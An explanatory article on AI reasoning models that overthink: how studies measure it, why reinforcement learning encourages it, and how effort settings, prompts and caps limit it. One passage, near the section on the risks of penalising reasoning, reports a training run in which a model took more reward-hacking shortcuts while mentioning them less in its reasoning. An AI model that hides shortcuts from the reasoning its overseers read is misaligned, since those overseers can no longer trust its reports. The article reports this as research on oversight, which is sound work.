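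Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each trajectory and scored it from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 3 means the agent kept interacting with its environment, 4 to 7 means it sometimes relied too much on its own reasoning, and 8 to 10 means it had stopped responding to feedback. The researchers withheld the result of the fix from the judge. They also left the word "overthinking" out of its instructions, in case the model already associated the word with a different meaning.

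To check the judge, four experts scored 20 randomly selected trajectories by hand. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.8, but the published graph has only four points, one for each model's average. If the correlation comes from those four points, the experts and the judge agreed on the order of the models except for one neighbouring pair. The experts also gave much higher scores, with averages between 3 and 9, compared with 0 to 4 for the judge. This reasonably supports using the judge to rank models, but gives little reason to trust its score on any one trajectory.

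Models with higher average overthinking scores solved fewer tasks. For each extra point, the solve rate was about 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 15.9 percentage points lower among other models. Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average, and the others scored 2.2.

The score doesn't measure how long an agent thinks. OpenAI's o1 averaged 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort, so the setting that uses more thinking tokens received the better, lower score. (Cuadron and colleagues describe the low-effort score as 35% higher, but these averages differ by 14%.) The score would also detect little overdeliberation on trivial choices. The judge's instructions give a 0 to an agent that applies the same failed fix three times, as long as it waits for each result. An agent that installed both CSV libraries and ran a dozen speed tests, one at a time, would also score well.

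### What the 43% saving means

The study's best-known result is that choosing the run with the lower overthinking score improved performance by almost 30% and cut costs by 43%. Both figures are right, but they have different baselines.

| Use of o1 | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run at low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Two runs at low effort, keeping the lower score | 27.3% | $800 |
| Three runs at low effort, keeping the lowest score | 30.3% | $1,200 |
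| One run at high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

No row is both 30% better and 43% cheaper than the same alternative. The 30% improvement is from 21.0% to 27.3%, which doubles the cost. The 43% saving is from $1,400 to $800, with slightly fewer tasks solved. The $800 also appears to exclude the cost of having the judge read two long trajectories, since it is exactly twice the cost of one low-effort run.

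Some of the improvement comes from having two attempts. At least one of the two runs was correct on 32.0% of tasks, so no method of choosing between them could exceed that. Choosing at random would have stayed at about 21%, so choosing by the score achieved a little over half of the possible gain. With four runs, the result fell back to 29.3%, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise.

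### Why the correlation doesn't show a cause

The correlation does not show that overthinking made the agents fail. It would look much the same if failure caused the overthinking, or if something else caused both.

The score partly measures failure. An agent that declares a task finished without applying its fix receives a 10 and, almost by definition, has failed the task. Hiding the test results from the judge doesn't solve this, because the judge can still see the error messages and the missing edit.

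Task difficulty could also cause both long reasoning and failure. In *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several mental skills, token use rose roughly exponentially with prompt difficulty for essentially every model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones across nearly all the models it examined, and treats length as a useful warning sign. But length can be a warning sign without causing the errors, so shortening the reasoning wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

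Cuadron and colleagues' regressions also compare averages for different models, so weaker models could account for much of the slope. In two model families, the smaller versions had higher overthinking scores, and smaller models usually solve fewer tasks anyway. The researchers suggest that these models struggle to understand their environment and fall back on internal reasoning after repeated failures, which would mean that the failures come before the overthinking.

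Comparing two runs of the same model on the same task gives better evidence, because the model and the difficulty stay fixed. The run with the lower overthinking score succeeded more often. But a run can go wrong early by chance, and the agent may then plan wildly because nothing works. To establish a cause, an experimenter has to change the amount of deliberation and measure the effect on the results. The study's comparison of effort settings comes closest to this, and the setting that used more thinking solved more tasks, 29.1% against 21.0%.

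### Results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 measure newer models. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) built an agent in which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, decides whether to use a tool and another model writes the final answer. They tried three models as the answer writer, using 500 competition maths problems and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that often requires looking things up. GPT-4.1 then labelled each run as over-reasoning, under-reasoning or adequate.

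GPT-4.1 flagged over-reasoning in 89.4% of Phi-4-reasoning's trajectories on the maths problems, 68.0% of Qwen3.5-4B's and 19.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Llama doesn't write out separate reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning was the most accurate, at 92.4% compared with Qwen's 87.6%, but it took 181 seconds per final answer, while Qwen took 70. On GAIA, Phi-4-reasoning took almost three times as long as Qwen and was slightly less accurate, at 11.5% compared with 12.1%.

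The labels are difficult to interpret because the researchers capped each response at 4,096 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning hit the cap on 164 of the 165 GAIA tasks and left 130 answers incomplete, yet GPT-4.1 labelled 62.4% of the trajectories as under-reasoning. The label may mean that the model used its tokens on the wrong things, or simply that the cap cut it off, but it can't mean that the responses were short. Every trajectory labelled as under-reasoning also had a wrong or incomplete answer so, as before, the judge may be labelling failed answers as reasoning problems.

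One result in the study concerns a small decision inside an agent. The agent spent 35 seconds per maths problem deciding about tools, although it rarely needed any, and 11 seconds per GAIA task, where it often did. The longer time on maths looks like overdeliberation, but the model may have been working out the problem during those 35 seconds, and the timing can't separate that from deciding about tools.

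*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured overthinking indirectly, by comparing models' listed prices per token with what they cost to use. The March version covered eight models on nine sets of tasks. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more in total. The May revision added agent tasks, bringing the total to twelve sets, and the figure rose to 32%. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a listed price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more across all the tasks.

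Thinking tokens explain most of the reversals in the March version. On one AIME question, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both gave the right answer by a similar method, but Gemini's cost 2.5 times as much. Recalculating every bill with thinking tokens priced at zero cut the average number of reversals per set of tasks from 6.1 to 1.8. The May version adds that reversals also occur with agents because one model may take ten times as many turns with its tools as another.

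A higher bill doesn't prove overthinking, since the more expensive model may have given better answers. The study also ran each model in only one configuration, and the configurations differed. Its largest reversal, a factor of 28, is between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had extended thinking switched off. The largest gap it reports between two models with thinking on is a factor of 6.2. As *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes, comparing models also doesn't show what would happen if a buyer kept the same model and changed its effort setting.

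The same model can use very different numbers of thinking tokens on the same question, which is the most useful result for someone measuring their own agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues sent AIME questions to three models six times each. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case it used 9.7 times as many. The standard deviation averaged 29% of the mean. Comparing one run before a change to an agent's instructions with one run after it is therefore almost useless. Averaging nine runs reduces the typical error to about 10%, which is enough to detect a 50% drop in token use but not a 5% drop.

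### Measuring choices between equal options

None of these studies shows whether a model thinks longer when its options are equally good. In the closest experiment, *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), Thomas Davidson asked people and models which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The question had no single correct answer. He varied how similar the two posts were in offensiveness, and measured how long 1,854 people took and how many tokens six reasoning models used.

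When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer than with other pairs, and the models used between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) more tokens. Gemini's reasoning summaries also mentioned secondary details, such as replies and numbers of likes, more often in these cases. Fredkin's paradox predicts this pattern, in which the model searches for smaller differences once the most important one disappears.

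The extra thinking may have been useful, because the posts still differed in topic, author and replies, which a careful moderator might want to consider. Davidson suggests using long reasoning to identify cases that a person should review, which makes sense if close cases are also important ones. He didn't vary the importance of the decision, and the models made a single judgement instead of working through a task with tools.

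In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave models logic puzzles with two, four or six correct solutions and told them that any would do. The models mostly kept returning the same one. On puzzles with six solutions, the solution a model returned most often made up 58% to 72% of its valid answers, whereas random picking would have put the most common one at about 26%. The models behaved as if they searched in a fixed order and reported the first complete solution, as a satisficing agent would. But these results concern which solution a model returns, not how many tokens it uses, and finding any solution to these puzzles takes work, unlike naming a file.

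*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) distinguishes recognising that a problem is difficult from deciding how much more work to give it. Two reasoners can agree on which problems are hard but differ in when they give up. An experiment on trivial choices would need the same distinction, because an agent might recognise that two libraries are nearly equal and keep comparing them anyway.

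No published study appears to give agents matched tasks that differ only in whether a choice matters. An experimenter could run one using the CSV job, by writing four versions of the request with the same code and the same two libraries, A and B.

| Version | The libraries | The data to export | Does the choice matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice | Both handle commas; the request says to use A | Addresses with commas | The agent has nothing to choose |
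| Equal options | Both handle commas | Addresses with commas | No |
| Harmless difference | B mishandles commas | Numbers and dates only | No |
| Real difference | B mishandles commas | Addresses with commas | Yes |

The extra thinking caused by having a choice is the average number of thinking tokens in the equal-options version minus the average in the no-choice version. This measure needs no answer key or judge, and it works even when a provider hides the reasoning, because the total still appears on the bill. If the averages were 6,800 and 5,000 tokens, the choice would have added 1,800 tokens, more than the 1,400 that perfect knowledge of the better library was worth in the earlier example.

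Comparing the last two versions shows whether the agent responds to the stakes, since the libraries and documentation are the same and only the data differ. A sensible agent would look at the data, see that the flaw can't affect an export without commas, and stop deliberating. An agent that used 7,000 tokens in one version and 7,100 in the other would be giving the decision the same attention whether or not it mattered.

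The experimenter should also count tool calls and questions to the user, since an agent can use those to deliberate without writing many thinking tokens. In the real-difference version, the experimenter also has to record which library the agent picked. An agent that always took the first library it saw would look quick in every version, but if the experimenter shuffled the order, it would corrupt the addresses half the time.

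Such a test would be fairly cheap. If token use varies by 29% between runs, as it did on the AIME questions, detecting a 500-token difference around an average of 5,000 takes about 130 runs of each version. All four versions would use roughly 3.4 million thinking tokens, which cost $85 at $25 per million, excluding input. Writing enough different tasks to show that the result isn't specific to CSV libraries would cost more.

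## Why training makes models think too long, and how training can shorten it

Developers turn a language model into a reasoning model mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write whatever led to the higher scores. In DeepSeek's published recipe for R1, as Raschka explains, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The only other thing that affects the score is a check on format.

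When training rewards only correct answers, a model that answers after 500 tokens scores the same as one that reaches the same answer after checking for another 5,000 tokens. If one check in fifty catches a mistake, checking scores slightly better on average, and training reinforces it. Nearly all the evidence for this explanation, and for the remedies, comes from maths problems and other questions with a right answer.

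### What a reward for correct answers encourages

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, turn the argument into a small mathematical model. A problem requires *K* successful moves. At each step, the reasoner tries to advance, idles or stops. Each attempt to advance succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the others went. Idling, which includes rechecking and rephrasing, achieves nothing. Stopping produces the answer, which is correct if at least *K* attempts have succeeded. Training then maximises

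E[*R*] − *λ*E[*T*]

where *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *T* is the number of steps, and *λ* is the charge per step. If the reward ignores length, *λ* is zero. The theorem is that, in this case, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal.

The proof compares two reasoners. The first always stops eventually, so it has some chance of stopping before it has enough successes. The second continues in those cases, which would turn some of the failures into correct answers with no penalty for the extra steps.

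Suppose a problem needs two successes and each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding. If the reasoner tries to advance at every step, its chance of solving the problem within *T* steps is 1 − (*T* + 1)/2^*T*.

| Steps | Chance of a correct answer | Average score with a charge of 0.02 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 68.8% | 0.61 |
| 8 | 96.5% | 0.80 |
| 12 | 99.7% | 0.76 |
| 20 | 99.998% | 0.60 |

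Without a charge, even the twentieth step raises the average score a little. With the charge, eight steps is the best length.

The theorem holds only if the reasoner can't tell when it has succeeded. The proof treats the number of attempts as independent of which ones succeed, but a reasoner that recognised its second success could stop there. It would take *K*/*p* = 4 steps on average and always be right, so it would get a perfect score at a finite length. The improved policy in the proof also stops at the second success, which contradicts the theorem as stated.

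The argument still explains a good deal. When a model is unsure of its answer, each extra check slightly improves its expected score. When it is sure, further checking neither raises nor lowers that score, so training doesn't discourage the habit.

Zhai and colleagues also assume that progress is never lost, so the theorem can't explain harmful overthinking, in which a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The theorem doesn't account for the limit developers put on response length, which makes endless reasoning a failure in practice. It also describes the best possible policy, which training may never find.

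The most important gap here is choices with no correct answer to reward. Any acceptable file name is right, so every amount of deliberation scores 1, and the reward neither encourages nor discourages deliberating about names. *K* is therefore zero, and the theorem doesn't apply because its proof needs *K* to be at least 1. The model probably deliberates about names out of habit, because it learned to keep checking on problems where checks sometimes helped and does the same where they can't.

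Some of the measurements in the same study fit this explanation. Zhai and colleagues took 1,880 correct solutions to maths problems from four models and cut them short. On average, each model could have given the same answer without the last 61% to 93% of its steps, depending on the model and the problem set. (When GPT-4o-mini had to work out the answer from what remained, the range was 31% to 60%.)

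Zhai and colleagues also sorted each model's answers to competition problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's longest answers were right only 44% of the time, compared with 93% in its most accurate group, so very long reasoning was a sign that the model was struggling. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's longest answers were still right 84% of the time. They interpret its long reasoning as a default style that has little to do with how easily the model reaches the answer. That style could easily carry over to choosing file names, although they tested only maths.

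### Missing information makes it worse

Models reason even longer about questions that nobody could answer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information. It wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. They also removed a necessary number from each of 582 grade-school word problems and compared responses to the incomplete and complete versions.

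| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o (no long reasoning) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |

The reasoning models used two to four times as many tokens when a number was missing, while GPT-4o used slightly fewer. But reasoning didn't always make the response worse, since o1 pointed out the missing number more often than GPT-4o did.

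DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included doubt that the question had an answer in 95.5% of cases, and this doubt appeared on average in about the second step. The later steps contained further analysis of the question, guesses at what the user meant and doubts about those guesses. Fan and colleagues suspect that training did too little to limit length. The reward may also contribute, because if every training problem has an answer, a response that reports missing information always scores 0, while a guess sometimes scores 1.

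The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the study can't show whether current models still do this. Anyone who runs a newer agent can check by removing one necessary fact from requests the agent handles well and comparing token counts with and without it over several runs.

Fan and colleagues define a question as missing a premise when a fact has been removed and the remaining facts no longer lead to exactly one answer. A trivial choice such as "Which of these file names is best?" also doesn't have exactly one answer, though no fact is missing. In both cases, a model that has learned to continue until it finds the answer may think for a long time.

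Models can also learn to overthink by imitation. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not normally reason at length, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. Its answers to word problems became much longer, whether or not a number was missing, and it pointed out missing numbers less often. A small model trained on a larger one's reasoning may therefore pick up its overthinking as well as its skill.

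### Signals that a model is ready to stop

Two lines of research suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to its next words contain some information about whether its reasoning is useful or repetitive. Without any such information, training could shorten reasoning only by cutting it indiscriminately.

Many reasoning models end their thinking by writing a special marker. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) developed SAGE, a method that searches for short reasoning to which the model already assigns high probability. SAGE generates several candidates for the next step of reasoning and keeps the chains with the highest average log-probability per token, measured over the whole chain so far. It stops as soon as one of the kept chains reaches the end marker.

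On 100 competition problems, an early version of the search raised a small model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut its average response from 3,419 tokens to 2,609, not counting the candidates that the search discarded. When the marker appeared in reasoning the search kept, it tended to rank first among the possible next tokens. Ordinary generation often misses these endings because it follows a single path and considers only the next token.

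Huang and colleagues then used SAGE in training to supply two of every eight practice answers, leaving the scoring rule unchanged. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 94.4% to 95.0%, while its average response fell from 5,640 tokens to 3,015. On the harder 2025 AIME, responses became 45% shorter and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.6%.

This result weakens the claim that any remedy must make the reward depend on length, which Zhai and colleagues draw from their theorem. Here the reward still ignored length, but the model practised on shorter solutions and learned from the ones that worked.

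In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar signal in tool calls, where a model has to select a function and fill in its inputs. They forced the model to stop thinking at the end of each sentence and checked the call it then made. In the workshop version of the paper, which covers small models, stopping at the best moment raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 94.2% and used 80% to 94% fewer tokens. The model would therefore have got more than half of its wrong calls right if it had stopped earlier. Like the figures for stopping at the first correct point in *Thinking Past the Answer*, the 94.2% is an upper limit that no agent can reach in use, because finding the best moment to stop requires hindsight.

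Song and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no answer key. At the end of each sentence, it compares the probability of the end marker with that of the most likely alternative token. With their usual setting, it stops the model if the alternative is no more than about 11% more likely than the marker. The rule raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average on six sets of tool-call tasks from 84.3% to 86.6%, with 23% fewer thinking tokens. But it lowered DeepSeek-R1-7B's average from 51.2% to 46.5%, and accuracy rose in only two of the six models. The rule captures only a small part of the gain possible from this signal.

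They also tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking with its thinking removed altogether. Its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 37.5% on one set of tasks that required several tool calls at once, but rose from 85.5% to 86.5% on a test of selecting the right tools from a list. Selecting a tool is more like choosing a library than solving an equation is, although the selection tasks still had right answers.

Cruder stopping signals can greatly reduce accuracy. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when two consecutive steps mentioned the same number. This cut its reasoning by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate figure before the final calculation.

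A rule based on the end marker might work for file names, because it doesn't require checking whether the answer is right. But it might also fail, because a model that tends to list alternatives may give the marker a low probability as long as it can generate another name. The rule also requires access to the model's token probabilities, so it suits developers and people who run open models better than customers of a provider that hides them.

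### How developers train for shorter reasoning

The most direct remedy is to set *λ* above zero. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), an early example, reported that two open reasoning models trained this way needed much less compute to run and kept most of their accuracy.

A penalty per token also settles the case of file names, which the theorem leaves open. If every acceptable name scores 1, the total score is 1 − *λT*, which is highest when the model doesn't deliberate at all. When training an agent, the developer doesn't have to specify a correct name, and only has to score the finished task and penalize all the tokens used along the way.

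The charge is hard to set because using the same one for every problem can train a model to give up on the hard ones. In the example above, 0.02 per step worked well for a problem that needed two successes. A problem that needs twenty would take about 49 steps to reach a 92% chance of success, and the charges would total 0.98. No length gives a positive score, so the best policy is to answer immediately and be wrong.

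Developers of several 2026 models vary the pressure instead. Most of the details below come from Raschka, and those on Muse Spark come from Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026).

| Model | How training limits length |
|---|---|
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | A charge per token, higher when the prompt requests less effort |
| DeepSeek V4 | A different length penalty for each reasoning mode |
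| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | Rewards adjusted for length on about 2.5% of training prompts |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | A token budget for each problem, in force during alternate phases of training |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | A token budget for each problem, with a score of −1 for exceeding it on simple checkable tasks |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | A penalty on thinking time |

Several of these methods also create the effort settings that users see. Published descriptions often leave out the numbers. For example, Thinking Machines Lab hasn't disclosed Inkling's reward formula or the size of its length penalty.

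Moonshot's method for Kimi K2.5 most directly addresses the problem of giving up. It sets a budget for each problem based on the lengths of the model's earlier correct answers. The budget applies only once the model solves that problem often enough, and training regularly returns to phases without it so that the model can still learn from long solutions. Moonshot found that a fixed budget could leave a model unable to benefit from extra thinking. When Moonshot tested the alternating method on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, token use fell by 25% to 30% with little change in benchmark scores.

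Meta found that the length of Muse Spark's reasoning changed less steadily during training. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then made it shorten its reasoning sharply, after which its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further. A developer who stopped training when the reasoning was shortest would have missed the later gains.

In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) adjust the length penalty according to a problem's difficulty. As motivation, they note that Qwen3-4B used 853 tokens to decide whether 3.8 is larger than 3.11, while GPT-4o used 13. Their method, DiPO, estimates a problem's difficulty from the length of a model's attempt at it, and raises the estimate slightly if the answer was wrong. It scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong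 one −0.2, then subtracts a length penalty that depends on the estimated difficulty. They report large token savings with no loss of performance.

As printed, however, the formula multiplies the length penalty by a factor that rises from 1 on easy problems to 2.6 on the hardest, so it penalizes each token more where the model needs more of them. On the hardest problems, a correct answer of 4,500 tokens scores 1 − 0.5 × 2.6 = −0.3, while a wrong answer of 200 tokens scores slightly higher, at about −0.26.

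Length is also a poor measure of difficulty for trivial choices. If a model writes 3,000 tokens about a file name, DiPO would count the name as a hard problem, which is the mistake that Fredkin's paradox predicts. Moonshot's budgets would probably work better here, because every attempt would be acceptable and the budget would apply from the start. Neither method accounts for how much a choice matters.

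These methods might still help with trivial choices if shorter reasoning carries over to other kinds of task, and some evidence suggests it does. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on about 1,300 pairs of long and short solutions to maths problems. The model then used 10% to 24% fewer thinking tokens on tool calls, with almost no change in accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, though, its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 61.5%.

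### The risks of penalising reasoning

The main objection to these remedies is that a model may learn to think too little. Huang and colleagues compared several earlier shortening methods on the same 500 competition problems. Most lowered accuracy by one to four percentage points. That loss may be acceptable on a test where every error appears in the score.

Some of an agent's mistakes don't affect its training score. Suppose training rewards an agent when the CSV export works and penalizes it for every token. Searching for other programs that read `legacy_notes` uses tokens and doesn't improve the export, so the penalty discourages that search as much as it discourages considering a seventh file name. A developer who wants to keep such checks has to include training tasks in which skipping them lowers the score, for example because a monthly report breaks.

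The other objection concerns oversight. People who supervise agents read their reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model under training pressure may write less of what they need to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a good score without properly doing the task, accidentally reached a model's written reasoning.

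*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the penalty, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although the first run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

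Google's penalty was based on the content of what the model wrote rather than its length, so the incident doesn't show that length penalties make models hide things. A length penalty is the same for admitting a shortcut as for an equally long comparison of two file names. It could still reduce openness indirectly, because an admission adds tokens without making the answer more correct. A developer could test this by training the same model with and without a length penalty, then counting the shortcuts each version takes but doesn't mention in its reasoning.

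## How to set the amount of thinking

Most people who run an agent can't retrain its model, but they can control how much it thinks in four ways. They should try the effort setting first, then see how well the model decides for itself when to think, then add instructions to the prompt, and cap tokens only as a last resort.

The providers' documentation explains these controls but gives few measurements. The best measurements come from an October 2026 study of effort settings. All of the study's tasks have a right answer or an automatic check, and they are more like easy and hard questions than choices between equally good options.

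### The effort setting

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most Claude models default to high, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. OpenAI offers up to seven values, from none to max, depending on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to medium, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set the effort to none. Google's Gemini 3 models have a similar control, `thinking_level`, which *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes as a limit on the depth of thinking. According to Google Cloud, operators can't turn thinking off on Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

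Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the effort setting affects not only thinking but also how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. At low effort, Claude tends to ask for more context instead of using tokens to find it. A lower setting can therefore save tokens on a trivial choice but take more of the programmer's attention.

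It can also remove useful checks. Anthropic warns that at low effort and with long agent prompts, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. One such check in the CSV job is searching for other programs that read `legacy_notes`.

The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as it does on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic therefore recommends an effort sweep, in which the operator runs the same tasks at several levels and compares quality, time and cost. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises people moving to GPT-5.6 from an older model to test their current setting and the one below it. A sweep needs several runs at each level because the number of thinking tokens varies widely between runs of the same question.

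Both companies recommend the highest levels only where the operator has measured a benefit. Anthropic adds that the max level can make Claude Opus 4.7 overthink some tasks that need less intelligence or that require output in a fixed structure. This is about the closest the documentation comes to discussing trivial choices.

Operators can also change the level partway through a conversation. On many recent models, this preserves the prompt cache, a stored record of earlier text that saves the model from processing it again, but changing the setting for the whole request can clear the cache. In a demonstration in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, switching from medium to low made the model reprocess 3,546 cached tokens.

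An operator could use this feature to run routine steps at low effort and risky ones at high effort. But the software that runs the agent would have to identify the routine steps in advance. A change in effort also takes effect only between responses, and a single stretch of reasoning may cover both the file name and the column.

### Models that decide whether to think

Many recent models decide for each request whether to think and for how long, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. Claude may answer a simple factual question directly but reason at length about a multistep maths problem. The effort level makes thinking more or less likely, but no level guarantees it. When an agent uses tools, the model usually does most of its reasoning in the first request after a new user message. It may do none in later requests that only process tool results, even at max effort.

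The other providers have similar features. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level. Google Cloud says operators can get the same kind of behaviour on Gemini 2.5 and earlier models by setting the thinking budget to −1.

Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 always use adaptive thinking, so operators don't need to turn it on. They should still check how much adaptive thinking saves. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model for demanding reasoning and long agent tasks, defaults to high effort, where it thinks before almost every reply.

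Another limitation of adaptive thinking for trivial choices is that it responds to how complex a request is, not to how much the result matters. Comparing two nearly equal libraries is complex when each has long documentation, so even a model that judges complexity perfectly could think about the choice for a long time, as Fredkin's paradox predicts. The documentation for adaptive thinking includes no test of such a case.

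### Instructions in the prompt

If a model still thinks too often at a suitable effort level, the operator can tell it to think less. Anthropic suggests telling the model that thinking adds latency, that it should think only when doing so will meaningfully improve the answer, and that it should respond directly when in doubt. The software that runs an agent can also add "Answer directly without deliberating" to individual messages, such as routine confirmations.

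Old instructions may be causing the problem, so it makes sense to check them before adding new ones. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that instructions to verify work, written for earlier models, can make Claude Opus 5 check too much, and it advises deleting them instead of rewording them. Similarly, an instruction such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" can make Claude Opus 4.6 use the tool when it doesn't need to.

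OpenAI recommends a narrower instruction for GPT-6 Astra, which tends to test small code changes more broadly than necessary. The suggested prompt tells the model not to write tests for reversible, low-impact changes that mirror the implementation, and to repeat testing only after new changes, failures or unresolved concerns. This is more relevant to trivial choices than a general request for less thinking, because it considers whether a change is reversible and how much impact it has. Prompts that tell a model to commit to an option also address the choice itself rather than the amount of thinking.

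Prompting a model to think less works better on some models than others. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still thought at medium effort and above when told to answer directly without deliberating. Its default effort is high, so the instruction fails unless the operator has already lowered the effort to low. Similar instructions don't reliably reduce thinking on Haiku 5.5 either. For both models, Anthropic recommends lowering the effort level instead.

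The finding about Fable 5.2 concerns whether the model thinks at all, so the instruction might still shorten the thinking. An operator can check this by comparing thinking tokens with and without the instruction. Anthropic recommends this kind of comparison for any prompt meant to change how much a model thinks, and suggests also measuring latency and answer quality.

### Hard caps on tokens

A hard cap stops the model when its output reaches a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic calls this setting `max_tokens` and OpenAI calls it `max_output_tokens`. Both count thinking and visible text together. If the model reaches the cap while it is still thinking, the operator pays for the tokens and may get no answer.

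Suppose an operator notices that an agent spends 3,000 tokens on file names and sets a cap of 2,000. The cap will stop the agent partway through its comparison instead of making it choose sooner, and the operator will pay for 2,000 tokens and then for another attempt. The cap will also interrupt any difficult step that needs more than 2,000 tokens. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output when first using its models, but a cap that high is far too high to prevent overdeliberation about a file name.

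A cap on each response doesn't limit the total tokens used in a task. In a loop, every request gets its own allowance, so forty requests capped at 16,000 tokens each could produce 640,000 tokens. Caps help prevent extreme bills, but they cut off thinking whether or not it is worthwhile.

Some older models accept a separate budget for thinking. This budget is a soft limit on Gemini 2.5 and earlier, according to Google Cloud. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject requests that set a thinking budget. Anthropic now offers an advisory budget for an entire agent task instead. The model takes this budget into account as it works, so it can finish in an orderly way near the limit, whereas a hard cap cuts it off mid-sentence.

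### What higher effort costs on tasks that don't need it

An operator can't easily tell whether a high setting was worth paying for. If an agent completes the CSV job at xhigh, the operator knows that it worked but not whether low would have been enough. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compare this to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair whose necessity the customer can't judge even afterwards.

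They ran eight models on the same tasks at different effort levels, with the same prompts and software. Four were proprietary (Claude Sonnet 5 and the three sizes of GPT-5.6, called sol, terra and luna). The other four, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, have public weights.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Runs at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Solves competition maths problems | 30 | 10 |
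| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | 198 | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Completes tasks in a command-line environment | 89 | 1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolves issues in real software projects | 44 | 1 |

One study measured waste using only tasks that a model had solved at every effort level. Higher effort couldn't have raised the success rate on these tasks, so any extra cost was wasted. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

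On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. The agent's calls to the model almost doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, which helped raise the input cost from $0.17 to $0.60. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied costs by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5 was using adaptive thinking in the study, but its cost still tripled at higher effort on tasks it could solve at low effort. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, Claude generally won't inflate its usage on simple tasks at higher effort. The study's tasks may not count as simple by Anthropic's standard, and a pass-or-fail test would miss any improvement in code quality. But an operator shouldn't rely on adaptive thinking to cancel out an effort setting that is too high.

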